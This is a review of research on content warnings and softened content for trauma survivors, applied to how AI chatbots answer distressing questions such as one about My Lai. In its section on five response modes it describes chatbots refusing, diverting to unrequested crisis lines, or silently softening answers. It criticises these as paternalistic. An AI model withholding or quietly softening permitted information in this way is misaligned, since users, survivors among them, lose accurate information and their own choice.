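# Warning and Softening AI Outputs for Trauma Survivors: What the Evidence Says

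## Trauma, content warnings and the ways an AI system can treat distressing material

A content warning tells people, before they see a text, image or film, that it may distress them. Softening makes the material itself less graphic or blunt by blurring, restyling, rewording or omitting parts of it. Broadcasters, teachers and social media companies use both, often with trauma survivors in mind (people who have lived through an event such as assault, abuse, war or a serious accident). AI chatbots now answer questions on almost any subject, including massacres and rape, so their developers also have to decide when to include warnings and how much to soften or withhold, usually without knowing whether the person asking is a survivor.

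### Trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder

In everyday speech "trauma" can mean almost any bad experience, but researchers use the word more narrowly. *Post-traumatic stress disorder* (Brewin, Atwoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a traumatic event as one with the potential to severely challenge a person's or a community's ability to adapt. It is only a potential because the same event overwhelms some people and not others. DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, is stricter and requires "actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence". A person may go through the event, witness it, or learn that it happened to a close relative or friend. Seeing the details only on a screen does not count unless it is part of the person's job, as it is for police officers who search websites for evidence of child abuse. By this definition an upsetting chatbot answer is not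 a new trauma for an ordinary user, but it may bring back distress from an earlier one.

Some survivors meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For adults, DSM-5 requires at least one symptom of re-experiencing the event, one of avoiding reminders, two negative changes in thinking or mood, and two changes in arousal, such as disturbed sleep or being easily startled. The symptoms must last at least a month and cause serious distress or interfere with daily life. The manual lists 20 symptoms, and Brewin and colleagues note that more than 600,000 combinations of them could in theory lead to the same diagnosis.

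Most adults are trauma survivors in the broad sense, but few have ever had PTSD. About 70% of adults in a 24-country survey of over 68,000 people had been through at least one traumatic event, and 30.5% had been through four or more, according to *Inclusive by Design*, a UXPA Magazine article for designers of websites and apps. According to the Pan American Health Organization's *Post-traumatic stress disorder*, 5.6% of people who experience a traumatic event go on to develop PTSD, and 3.9% of the world's population has had it at some point.

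Those rates come from surveys of symptoms after an event picked at random from each person's list. Most other studies use the worst event and get higher figures, and Brewin and colleagues put the lifetime rate in the United States at about 8%. The risk also depends on the kind of event. In one sample of American adults under 45, 20.9% of those who had suffered assaultive violence developed PTSD. Most people, though, do not develop lasting illness. Across 54 studies that followed people after a trauma, an average of 65.7% had few or no symptoms throughout, and another 20.8% had early symptoms and recovered.

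A chatbot that treated every survivor as a patient would therefore misjudge most of them. But one tuned to the typical survivor could still work badly for the minority who are most easily hurt. People who have suffered violence may well be over-represented among those who ask about it.

### Intrusions, triggers and avoidance

An intrusion is an unwanted memory or image that comes to mind by itself. In *Capturing Intrusive Re-experiencing in Trauma Survivors’ Daily Lives Using Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kleim, Graham and colleagues (2013) asked 46 survivors of assaults and road accidents to carry an electronic diary for a week and record each intrusion as it happened. They recorded 294. Intrusions are mostly sensory; for example, a driver suddenly sees the headlights coming again. Participants with PTSD had only marginally more intrusions than those without, but their intrusions felt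 more as if the event were happening now and brought more fear, helplessness, anger and shame. The study included only people who had had an intrusion in the previous week, so it cannot show how common intrusions are among survivors in general.

A trigger is anything that sets off a trauma memory or symptom in a particular person. The most frequent triggers in the diaries resembled a sight, sound or other sensation from the event, and survivors often do not know what set a memory off. Wegerer, Blechert and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship between Fear Conditionability and Aversive Memories*, retell the case of Reemtsma, a man whom kidnappers held in a cellar. Footsteps or a knock later brought the memories back, because he used to hear his captors walk up and knock before they came in.

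The same researchers reproduced a mild version of this in the laboratory. They played 66 healthy women two neutral sounds, a typewriter and a ticking clock, and followed one of the two with violent film clips on six of its eight plays. About half an hour later they played both sounds quietly within a recording of a murmuring crowd, and the sound paired with the clips brought back memories of them. A film clip is a weak substitute for an assault, but the experiment shows how something like a ticking clock can become a trigger that no one writing a warning would think to mention.

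Avoidance, or keeping away from reminders of a trauma, is a symptom of PTSD. PAHO cautions that it may make re-experiencing worse over time and so keep the disorder going. In experiments, the word just means choosing not to view the material. The two senses are easy to confuse, but someone who skips one article about a shooting because they have had a long day is not showing a symptom.

### Survivors who ask chatbots

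Little is known about how many survivors take their questions to a chatbot. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026) is an article for Our Wave, an American charity that runs an online community for survivors of sexual harm. It cites a nationwide survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault. According to the article, one in four or more used AI chatbots when trying to work through what had happened to them.

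Both numbers match the survey behind *Bridging the Gaps* (2026), a report from the National Sexual Violence Resource Center (NSVRC) in the United States. Laura Sinko, who is also Our Wave's research director, carried out the survey with Kayleigh Izzo at Temple University in the spring and summer of 2025. However, the report gives no figure for chatbots. It lists social media, news media, friends and family, websites and search engines as the most common sources of information. Holden's wording also leaves unclear whether "one in four" refers to the survivors (about 65 people) or to all 645 respondents (about 161 people). Many of the respondents were supporting a survivor or belonged to the general public. Sinko and Izzo recruited through online research platforms and social media, which favors people who are comfortable online, and NSVRC calls the survey too small for a comprehensive overview.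 The figure is fair evidence that survivors use chatbots this way, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many do.

Other sources do not settle the number either. The child-safety organization Thorn surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 in 2025. Among those who had had an online sexual interaction, 15% had afterwards sought advice from a chatbot or AI companion, according to Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids response to online harm*. These respondents are a different population, and an online sexual interaction is a broader category than assault. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a review of 40 papers on chatbots and partner or sexual violence, concludes that little is known about how people use these tools. Twenty-six of the papers describe chatbots built for survivors, for example to document or report violence, rather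 than the general-purpose systems most people have on their phones.

Survivors in the NSVRC survey named shame or stigma (52%) and fear of disclosure (51%) as major barriers to getting help, and respondents most wanted anonymity and round-the-clock availability from a digital service. This helps explain the attraction of chatbots, which people can use at any hour without giving a name, although the company behind the chatbot may keep the conversation.

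### Where content warnings came from and what kinds there are

Content warnings predate the debate over them. *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* (Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues, 2022) notes that Britain has had a film classification system since 1912. The idea of "triggering" also has a long history in psychiatry. The phrase "trigger warning" caught on in feminist web forums and blogs, where people put it above posts about rape or abuse so that other survivors could decide whether to read on. Students and teachers then brought it to American universities. In a 2016 survey, 428 of 841 US professors (51%) reported some use of content warnings in their classes. Book publishers, comics, museums and social media have adopted them too.

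The notices differ in the information they give. An age rating gives a minimum age and little else. The European system for computer games adds content descriptors such as "violence" or "gambling". A trigger warning is meant for people with a trauma history, while a content note or content description describes the material without any prediction of how people will feel. Social platforms also use sensitive-content screens, which blur an image and display a warning over it until the viewer chooses to uncover it. Charles and colleagues prefer "content warning" as the general term, partly because triggers are so individual and unpredictable.

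Their review gathered 136 documents from 32 countries and sorted the 2,209 warnings in them into 14 categories. Violence was the largest, with 536, followed by sex and by stigma, which includes racism. Smaller categories include death, abuse, mental health and flashing lights. Warnings in the arts tend to give more detail, to let visitors choose, while those in health settings tend to give less, for fear that the warning itself might be triggering. Only 18 of the 136 documents reported any empirical research, so the typology shows what people warn about but provides little evidence on whether the warnings work.

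Like all such lists, it is also limited because nearly every category is a topic, whereas the triggers in the diary study were mostly sensory resemblances. A "violence" label can warn a survivor who has difficulty with violence as a subject, but for someone like Reemtsma, a harmless story with a knock at the door might be worse than a violent one.

Psychologists have since tested warnings in experiments and found that they have weak effects on distress. They usually report such results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.2, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above roughly 58% of the other group, and at 0.5, above roughly 69%.

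### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened at My Lai, the Vietnamese hamlet where American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed civilians on March 16, 1968. The chatbot could respond in five broad ways.

- It can answer plainly. The reply tells how the soldiers met no resistance, shot women, children and old men, many of them in a ditch, and raped women and girls. It explains how a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, intervened, and why counts of the dead run from 347 to 504. A plain account can be complete without dwelling on wounds.
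- It can warn. The account stays exactly the same, but a line above it states that it describes mass killing and sexual violence, and perhaps adds that some readers may find it upsetting.
- It can soften. The reply might report that many villagers "lost their lives", leave out the rapes, or show a well-known photograph only in blurred form.
- It can ask, or offer a choice of detail. It might check whether the user wants an outline or a full account, or give three sentences and offer the rest.
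- It can refuse. This may be an open statement that it will not discuss the subject, or a diversion, such as general remarks on the tragedy of war or the number of a crisis line nobody asked for.

These approaches can be combined, as in a short plain answer that ends with an offer of more detail. They differ most in who makes the decision. The user still chooses after a warning or a question, but a system that softens or refuses has chosen for them, and a softened answer may give no sign that anything is missing. Overriding or pre-empting a competent person's choice for their own good is paternalism, and survivors have experienced it before. One participant in the NSVRC focus groups objected to "seeing us as broken individuals that can't handle anything". Another recalled the response to a disclosure during treatment: "They said we don't talk about that here."

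The right choice would be easier to find if the system knew who was asking, but people with different needs might type the same request. A student writing an essay about a war needs an account that includes the rapes, because the history is wrong without them. A veteran of that war may need the facts just as much and find them far harder to read. Brewin and colleagues cite a study of American Vietnam veterans in which having harmed civilians or prisoners was associated with higher odds of PTSD than combat exposure was.

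### How a conversation differs from a film or a lecture

Most of the controlled research on warnings and softening uses films, readings and social media posts that someone other than the viewer chose. In a chat, the user has usually chosen the subject. A person who asks about a massacre already knows the answer will involve killing, so a warning about it adds little. A warning is more informative when the user doesn't expect the distressing part, as when someone asks for the history of a province before a holiday, or knows about the shootings at My Lai but not the rapes.

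The user can also set the level of detail. A chatbot can give the outline in two sentences, leave out the deaths of children on request, or go through the court-martial evidence line by line, while a film shows everyone in the room the same scene at the same speed. The user can stop easily and privately, whereas a student who walks out of a lecture does so in front of the class.

Sometimes the distressing material is the user's own experience. Holden describes survivors asking whether to report an assault, or whether what happened to them "counts" as one. A warning that the conversation may touch on sexual violence would be an odd reply to those questions. The charity Our Wave argues in *Intentional by Design* (2026) that a content warning or an escape button is not enough, and that survivors need to stay in control of the whole experience. This is a design principle, not a test result, but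 it is close to trauma-informed care, which means running services so that they are safe and respectful for survivors without needing to identify them.

Chat is the harder case in other respects. A film classifier has watched the film, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until the user asks for it, so nobody can check or label it in advance. The answer may also be the only one the person reads. Holden cites a study in which people shown an AI summary above their search results clicked through to a source only 8% of the time. A moviegoer who dislikes a cut version can look for the original, but someone who has read a softened account of My Lai may not know there is more to find.

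## Experiments on whether warnings reduce distress

People who favor content warnings usually argue that a warning lets someone skip the material or prepare for it, so that it upsets them less. Since 2018, psychologists have tested whether this preparation works by warning some people and not others about novels, films and mock Instagram feeds. They have found fairly consistently that warnings make people more anxious before the material and leave their reaction to the material itself almost unchanged.

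### Preparation and expectation

Research on emotion regulation, the ways people strengthen or weaken their own feelings, gives some reason to hope that warnings help. Sanson, Strange and Garry (2019), in *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful*, describe a 1998 experiment in which some viewers were told to reappraise a disgusting film clip, or think about it in a less upsetting way. They reacted less strongly than the other viewers, both in their own ratings and in bodily measures. If a warning prompts people to do something like this unasked, they should feel better afterwards than people who had no warning. Bellet, Jones and McNally (2018), in *Trigger warning*, add that unpleasant events cause less distress when people can predict them or feel some control over them.

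Other research suggests that warnings can increase distress. One possible reason is the nocebo effect, in which people suffer a bad outcome because they expect it. Medicine has many examples. *Does Trauma-Informed Care Have a Place in Audiology?*, a review for hearing specialists, notes that patients are more likely to feel dizzy or vomit during balance tests if the clinician has told them they may. Someone who reads that a film is disturbing might likewise watch for signs of being disturbed, and find them. Sanson and colleagues add that people may remember material as worse because they were told it was bad, and that trying not to think about it can bring more unwanted thoughts. In two studies, from 1984 and 1997, viewers who knew that disturbing footage was coming were more upset by it.

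Both accounts allow for some tension before the material appears, since bracing for something is uncomfortable even when it helps. They make different predictions about distress after exposure. People who saw a warning should report less distress if warnings help them prepare, and more if warnings work like a nocebo. Studies therefore need to measure distress after exposure as well as anxiety beforehand to tell the two accounts apart.

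### The standard experiment

Most of the studies follow the same plan. Researchers recruit students or paid online workers, often with a cover story about reading styles or social media, and ask them to rate their feelings. A computer then decides at random who gets a warning. Everyone reads or watches the same kind of distressing material and rates their feelings again. Because of the random assignment, the groups should differ only in the warning, so any reliable difference in their ratings should come from it.

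In many of these experiments, participants could not skip the material without leaving the study. This design isolates whether a warning helps people prepare, but it removes the choice that a warning is also meant to give. Ethics committees also often require consent forms to tell volunteers roughly what to expect, so the "unwarned" group may already have had a mild warning.

Bellet and colleagues ran the first published experiment of this kind on trigger warnings. They recruited Americans through an online work platform, excluded anyone who had been through a trauma such as rape or a natural disaster, and analyzed data from 270 people with an average age of 37. Participants read three mildly distressing literary passages as a baseline, then ten more, five neutral and five graphic, including the murder scene from *Crime and Punishment*. Before each graphic passage, 133 participants saw a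 warning that it was disturbing and might set off anxiety, "especially in those who have a history of trauma". The other 137 saw only a notice that the next passage was coming. After each passage, participants rated their anxiety on a slider from 0 to 100.

The warnings made no detectable difference to anxiety, which changed by about one point more in the warned group, well within what chance would produce. Warned participants did expect a future trauma to damage them more, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings for other people were also about 5 points higher. Among participants who strongly believed that words can cause harm, those who saw warnings became more anxious, by about 6 points. Among those who believed this only weakly, the warned group was slightly less anxious, but the difference was not reliable.

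These secondary findings got a lot of attention, but the evidence for them was always weak. The effects on beliefs barely reached statistical significance, and Sanson and colleagues pointed out that some of the results might not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. In a follow-up published in 2020, college students saw the same warning before graphic passages. They also answered questions about vulnerability and whether words cause harm, according to FIRE, an American free-speech organization. The original effects did not replicate in this larger sample. They again failed to replicate in an experiment with trauma survivors, and the three original researchers then concluded that the 2018 results may have been a false positive. The null result for anxiety has held up much better.

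### Stories, films and the thoughts that follow

Anxiety is only one form of distress. Someone might feel calm at the end of a film but have its images come back an hour later. Sanson and colleagues therefore measured negative mood, intrusive thoughts and attempts at avoidance in six experiments with 1,394 people. Some were psychology students in New Zealand, and the rest were online workers, nearly all of them American.

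Two of the experiments used short stories, and four used clips from public service campaigns about car crashes and domestic abuse. Each clip had a milder version in which, for example, the speeding driver narrowly escapes. The warnings were short. One read "TRIGGER WARNING: The following story contains violence and death", and the film warning added that viewers might find the content disturbing. The unwarned group had no information about what was coming, and the researchers had told everyone that the study was about writing styles or learning. This largely avoids the problem of consent forms that tell participants what to expect.

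Afterwards the participants rated their mood and then spent about three minutes reading an article about atoms or cells, pressing a key whenever the story or film came back into their minds. This measure is useful because it records intrusions as they happen, like the electronic diaries that Kleim and colleagues gave to survivors. Finally, the participants filled in a questionnaire about intrusions and avoidance and answered questions on the article.

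In the experiment that asked about expectations, warned participants expected the film to be much more negative than the others did, with an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.2. But their feelings afterwards hardly differed. On a mood scale with a range of 40 points, the warned group scored a quarter of a point worse (d = 0.02). They recorded about 0.25 fewer intrusive thoughts while reading (d = −0.04), and reported slightly fewer intrusions (d = −0.12) and slightly less avoidance (d = −0.05) on the questionnaire. For comparison, Sanson and colleagues cite a review that found psychological therapy for PTSD had an effect of −1.60 on symptoms.

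The mood ratings were sensitive enough to show a difference between an unpleasant film and a milder one. Among participants who saw no warning, those who watched the more unpleasant clip scored about 5 to 9 points worse on the same scale than those who watched the milder version. Only 16 people across the six experiments quit right after seeing a warning, so the most sensitive participants had not all left before the film began.

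These results all rely on what people report about themselves. Sanson and colleagues mention older electric-shock studies in which people's bodies reacted less when they could predict the exact moment of the shock, even though they rated it as equally unpleasant. A warning might conceivably have a similar bodily benefit that questionnaires don't detect. But a line of text at the start of a film doesn't tell viewers exactly when the distressing part will come, and physiological studies of trigger warnings have mostly found raised heart rate and other signs of stress in response to the warnings.

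### Survivors and people with PTSD

One objection to averaging results over the general public is that the warnings were meant only for people whom the material might remind of something that happened to them.

In their last experiment, Sanson and colleagues asked participants about past trauma. They found that 89% had been through at least one potentially traumatic event, and nearly half of the sample reported an event that had bothered them a lot for a month or more. In that group, warned viewers of the more unpleasant film felt slightly worse afterwards than unwarned ones (d = 0.19), but with about 35 people in each condition, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a moderate benefit to a fairly large harm. Among viewers whose own trauma matched the film, such as survivors of a serious crash who watched a crash, warned viewers felt slightly better than unwarned ones (d = −0.26),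 but this estimate also came from a small sample and was just as uncertain.

In *Helping or Harming?*, Jones, Bellet and McNally (2019) repeated the experiment with 451 survivors of trauma that met the strict DSM-5 definition, using passages from world literature. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Warnings again did not reduce anxiety after reading, which was again the main measure.

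The researchers then looked at the people warnings should help most. Warnings did not help participants who reported a PTSD diagnosis, or those whose scores on a symptom questionnaire indicated probable PTSD. They did not help even when the researchers compared only responses to passages that participants said reminded them of their own trauma. That last result is the most relevant to survivors, because warnings are meant for cases like an assault survivor about to read a scene of assault.

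In the discussion section of the preprint, which barnoldlaw's *Trigger Warnings* (2019) reproduces, Jones and colleagues report that warnings raised anxiety in people with more severe PTSD symptoms. Jones told the Seattle newspaper The Stranger that this was probably "a very small increase in anxiety". Earlier research cited by Bellet and colleagues also found that people with more severe symptoms had a stronger bodily response to warnings. Together with the film experiment's results, which leaned the same way, these findings make a small adverse effect plausible in this group. However, the anxiety finding is a subgroup result, and Jones and colleagues say it needs testing in several more studies.

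### Trauma centrality

Survivors who had received warnings scored higher on trauma centrality at the end of the session than survivors who had not. Trauma centrality is the degree to which a person sees a trauma as a core part of who they are, measured by a questionnaire about the event's place in their identity and life story. Jones and colleagues found this result the most worrying. In the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *The Following News Release Contains Potentially Disturbing Content*, Jones said it was surprising for "a few trigger warnings in a short experiment" to have such an effect.

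Survivors who see a trauma as central to their lives tend to have more PTSD symptoms. In a study that followed people over time, this centrality predicted later symptoms, but symptoms did not predict later centrality. Part of the improvement from therapy also seems to go along with a fall in centrality. Jones and colleagues conclude that anything that increases centrality works against recovery. They suggest that warnings increase it by implying that trauma leaves people permanently fragile, when most survivors recover well.

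Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion goes well beyond what was measured. Participants filled in the questionnaire shortly after reading the warnings, and the warnings in these experiments single out people with a history of trauma. A survivor who had just read several of them could plausibly give more weight to the trauma for a while. A single session cannot show whether the change lasts until the next day or leads to any symptoms. The researchers also describe the effect as small. The vulnerability finding is a reason for caution, because it was also a small shift on a questionnaire about beliefs, and it disappeared when the same laboratory looked again.

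The finding is still of some use in deciding how an AI system should word its warnings. If warnings do raise centrality, a notice that makes a claim about survivors, such as "this may be hard for trauma survivors", is more likely to be the cause than one that only describes the content, such as "this describes a shooting". However, Jones and colleagues think that even a bare content note may imply something about survivors.

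### The anxiety before the material

In the experiments with literature, participants gave their ratings after reading each passage, so the results could not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the passage. In *A nervous wait*, Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023) separated these effects in three studies of the sensitive-content screens that Instagram puts over graphic pictures.

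In the first study, 263 Instagram users scrolled through a simulated feed for five minutes. About a third of the pictures were unpleasant and covered by a screen, and users could uncover them or move on. Users were clearly more anxious at the end than at the start. Either the screens or the pictures beneath could have caused this, because everyone saw the screens and nearly everyone saw some of the pictures.

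In the second study, all 203 participants saw 40 pleasant or neutral images and 20 covered ones that they could not open. Half saw covers with Instagram's blur and warning, and the other half saw plain grey covers. The warnings raised anxiety (d = 0.39) even though participants saw no distressing pictures, while anxiety stayed level in the grey group. Some people in the grey group had guessed that the covers hid something nasty, but their anxiety did not change. Among warned participants who believed the same, anxiety rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 6 to 24.

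In the third study, 220 people saw 20 unpleasant pictures for five seconds each, and half of them saw a warning screen first. Anxiety rose steeply in both groups and by about the same amount. It should have risen more in the warned group if the warning's effect added to that of the pictures, and less if the warning helped people prepare. The study used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, to measure the strength of this result. For anxiety, the data were about six times as likely if the warning made no difference as if it did. For negative mood, the ratio was only about two to one, which is weak evidence, and what difference there was pointed to warned participants feeling worse.

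The pattern makes sense if the warning's effect is real but small compared with that of the pictures. A person who is a little nervous before seeing a mutilated body ends up about as upset as a person who was calm. One subgroup did not fit the pattern. Among the 45 participants who had never come across such screens, negative mood rose by about 12 points with warnings and 7 without. With so few people, this difference may well be due to chance, and Takarangi and colleagues advise against making much of it.

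Participants in the second and third studies had no control over what they saw or for how long, which may itself have been stressful. Everyone also knew from the consent form that graphic images might appear, which could have made them all somewhat anxious and so hidden part of the difference between the groups.

### The combined estimate

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, did this for every eligible experiment they could find. They found 407 records, removed duplicates to leave 236, read 20 in full and included 12. To qualify, a study had to use a warning that the upcoming content might touch on people's past experiences, not just a general label such as a PG-13 rating.

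These 12 reports yielded 144 effect sizes because most measured several things. Results from the same participants tend to be similar, so treating each as independent would make the estimate look more certain than it is. The researchers used a three-level model to account for this.

The table's effect sizes for the four outcomes come from the January 2022 preprint, as reported in a summary of the same title on Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention website. The abstract of the published version contains no figures. Its conclusions on distress, anticipation and learning are the same, but it describes the findings on avoidance as mixed. The study counts come from *Caution*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the published version.

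| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (d) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after exposure | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anticipatory anxiety | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

An effect size (d) can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen warned person scores higher than a randomly chosen unwarned person. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It is about 62% for anxiety before the material (d = 0.43) and about 51% for distress afterwards (d = 0.02), where 50% would mean no difference between the groups.

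The confidence interval for anticipatory anxiety is wide, corresponding to chances from about 53% to 71%. Warnings do seem to make people more anxious beforehand, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to fairly large. The interval for distress after exposure is narrow, from 49% to 53%, which is stronger evidence against a meaningful benefit than simply failing to find one. If the estimate is right, the average benefit is at most a twentieth of a standard deviation, far too little for anyone to notice.

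Warned people expect to feel bad and do feel anxious while they wait, but on average the material then upsets them no more than it would have without a warning. This result counts against the nocebo account. It gives little support to critics who predicted that warnings would make readers more fragile, or to advocates who predicted that warnings would make the text easier to bear.

Why people fail to prepare is less clear. Bridgland attributes it to warnings usually telling people that they may react badly but not what to do about it. Takarangi and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, imagining a trigger warning did not bring strategies such as reappraisal to mind. In the other, people at first spent less time on warning screens than on neutral ones, when they could have been preparing. People do cope better with unpleasant films when they are explicitly told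 to reappraise or accept their feelings. Bridgland still gives warnings in class, but tells students that a warning alone will not change how they feel and encourages them to actively manage their reactions.

### How far the evidence reaches

Although most samples were drawn from the general public, only two of the 144 effect sizes in the pooled result came from samples without any trauma survivors, according to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023). People in treatment are less well represented. La Sala, Cooper and Robinson, three Australian suicide-prevention researchers who reviewed the meta-analysis in the National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, note that the samples were mostly non-clinical adults in Western countries. They would like to see studies of young people and of other cultures. In Australia, for instance, it is customary to warn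 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander viewers that a program contains images or names of people who have died. Seeing these can violate a strongly held prohibition, which is a different problem from feeling anxious.

Warnings could also have a worthwhile benefit for a small group even though the pooled effect is close to zero. If they reduced distress by half a standard deviation for one person in ten and did nothing for the others, the overall effect would be −0.05, just inside the confidence interval. This is unlikely because Jones and colleagues looked for a benefit among the most obvious candidates, survivors with probable PTSD and survivors reading about their own kind of trauma, and did not find one. Warnings might still help a group that nobody has tested separately, such as people in the first weeks after an assault.

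The material was mild compared with what some survivors have lived through, because researchers cannot ethically show people something likely to cause lasting harm. They use novels, road-safety films and standard sets of photographs instead. Even so, anxiety in the third Instagram study rose by more than it does in some laboratory procedures designed to cause stress, so there was plenty of distress for a warning to reduce.

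Nearly all of the experiments lasted one session, so they cannot show whether small effects build up over hundreds of warnings or whether people get used to the warnings and stop noticing them. Bridgland and colleagues raise the first possibility. The PsyPost article *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution new research indicates* says that almost everything known before a more recent diary study came from controlled settings. The diary study followed people's encounters with warnings in daily life, but it mainly examined what they chose to view.

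The field is also small. Jones and Bellet worked together on the 2018 experiment, the student replication and the survivor study, and Bridgland, who led the meta-analysis, also worked on the Instagram studies. Much of the data they pooled was therefore their own. This overlap is less troubling because Sanson and colleagues, working in a different laboratory with different materials, found that warnings had an effect of 0.02 on mood after exposure, the same as the pooled figure. The Harvard group also published replications that undermined its own earlier claims, which would be surprising if it were set on proving that warnings do damage. Eleven of the 12 reports concluded that warnings were ineffective, and the other held that their benefits and risks were hard to separate.

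More recent work has not changed the estimate. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment published in *Cognition and Emotion*. The experiment found that wording affects how people respond, but warnings still did not reduce distress.

### Harm or cost

Present evidence suggests that the anxiety warnings cause is unpleasant but may be worth accepting, and that it doesn't leave people worse off in a way that matters. In the Instagram study with no distressing pictures, 20 warnings in five minutes left people "somewhat" anxious on average. When distressing pictures followed, anxiety rose by about as much in the warned group as in the unwarned group. La Sala and colleagues add that some anxiety beforehand may serve a purpose. It is arguably useful, for example, if it leads someone to put off reading an article until the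 next day.

Whether the drawbacks of warnings are acceptable depends on their benefits. Jones and colleagues argue that proof of harm is unnecessary, because a practice with no benefit should stop anyway. This would be convincing if warnings were meant only to reduce distress, but a reader who commented below the 2020 press release wrote that they were never meant to soften the blow, only to give survivors a choice. The British Psychological Society's article takes a similar view and calls abandoning warnings completely "uncalled for". Experiments in which everyone has to read the passage can't settle this disagreement, because participants can't use the warning to decide whether to read it.

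The anxiety a warning causes is harder to justify when the warning tells people nothing new. Most participants in these experiments had little idea what was coming, so a single line could sharply raise their expectations. A chatbot user who has asked about a massacre already knows what is coming, so a warning would probably cause less anxiety than it did in the experiments, but it would also be less help in deciding whether to read the answer.

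The other risk is repeating the warning. A film has one at the start, but a chatbot could put one above every reply in an hour-long conversation about the same assault. Participants in the Instagram study became more anxious after seeing a series of warnings with nothing behind them, and a survivor might react similarly if each practical answer came with a warning.

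## Experiments and diaries on whether warnings change what people view

Defenders of content warnings often say that experiments on distress measure the wrong thing. In their view, a warning works if it gives survivors the information to decide whether to read on, whatever they choose. Britney Summit-Gil, on the website The Society Pages, describes people who hyperventilate until they cannot use their hands or feet, and welcomes warnings as an "informed choice" about whether to risk that. Schantz (2023), in *Contra Khalid*, argues that critics who cite data on anxiety and intrusive thoughts "fundamentally miss the point". Schantz's argument rests more on respect than on choice, but in one of the essay's examples a professor also tells students they may skip a difficult class.

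This defense is compatible with high viewing figures, because someone who reads a warning and looks anyway has also made a choice. A "contains nuts" label on a cake is useful if people with a nut allergy put the cake back, even though most people buy it anyway. If warnings work the same way, some people should skip material they would otherwise have seen, these should mostly be the people it would hurt, and they should be better off for skipping it. Researchers have measured how many people skip and whether those people have more symptoms than others, but they have hardly looked at whether skipping helps them.

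### Instagram's blurred pictures

The best-known figures come from two studies of Instagram's sensitive-content screens in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2023). In the first, about 80% of the Instagram users surveyed said they would uncover a blurred image if they came across one. In the second, participants saw a single blurred image and could uncover it or click "next photo", and about 85% uncovered it.

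The screens are meant to help people with mental health problems in particular, so the researchers also asked about depression, PTSD symptoms and general wellbeing. They found no evidence that people with more severe symptoms were more likely to leave the image covered. In the first study, these people were, if anything, keener to look. *The Dark Side of Curiosity* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Bellet, 2020) reports that the wish to uncover the image was especially common among people with higher depression and lower wellbeing, and Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) adds PTSD symptoms. Bridgland's doctoral thesis, *Is forewarned forearmed?* (2021), suggests that vulnerable people may be the least likely to be deterred. But this pattern appeared in what people said they would do, and later work on what people actually clicked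 did not find it.

That later work also tested more than one image, because someone might uncover the first screen out of surprise, dislike the result and leave the rest alone. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) showed people a series of screens mixed in with neutral and pleasant pictures. About 85% uncovered the first screen in the mock feed, and 52.7% uncovered every screen they came to. People with higher levels of depression or other vulnerabilities uncovered the screens about as often as everyone else.

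The researchers conclude that the screens fail to deter people. That is true of most people, but without a screen Instagram would show the picture to everyone who scrolled that far, so a screen that 85% of people uncover keeps the picture from the other 15%. *A nervous wait*, which uses some of the same data as the mock-feed research, reports that participants uncovered an average of 70.7% of the unpleasant images they came to. They left about three in ten covered, a substantial reduction in exposure even though nearly everyone (94.7%) uncovered at least one.

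It is hard to know how many of those pictures people skipped because of the warning. Some participants were rushing, with about 8% averaging less than a second per screen, and may have left pictures covered just to finish sooner. But the experiment also encouraged people to look, because the researchers had told them they would be asked about the images afterwards. The researchers excluded 34 of the 300 people they recruited for saying they had uncovered screens because they thought the task required it, but others may have felt the same pressure without reporting it.

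### Comparisons with unwarned viewers

*Study finds trigger warnings may not benefit those they intend to help* (Staloch, 2022) describes an experiment by Bridgland and Takarangi with 199 people recruited through Flinders University in Australia. Everyone first watched eight minutes of a film showing a violent sexual assault, then looked at still images. Before the images, half saw a warning that the content might be distressing, and the other half saw only an instruction to continue when ready. This comparison helps separate the effect of the warning from other reasons people look or move on. Participants could click "stop viewing" to replace an image with a blank screen.

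Only 12% of participants chose to cover images, and neither the warning, their anxiety, nor any history of trauma related to sexual assault made a difference.

The experiment is a weak test of the argument that warnings let people choose what to view, though. Participants could cover an image only after it appeared, whereas a warning is meant to let people decide beforehand. They had also just watched the assault scene, so anyone determined to avoid the subject had probably stayed away or dropped out. Only about 24 people showed avoidance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

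Gainsburg and Earl (2018), in *Trigger warnings as an interpersonal emotion-regulation tool*, did find that warnings increased avoidance. In one of their studies, 276 Americans chose between videos, some with trigger warnings and some without. People expected to feel worse watching the videos with warnings, and this expectation statistically accounted for their avoiding those videos more. In a separate survey of 80 people, those who saw trigger warnings as protective rather than coddling expected more anxiety from the material and were more inclined to avoid it.

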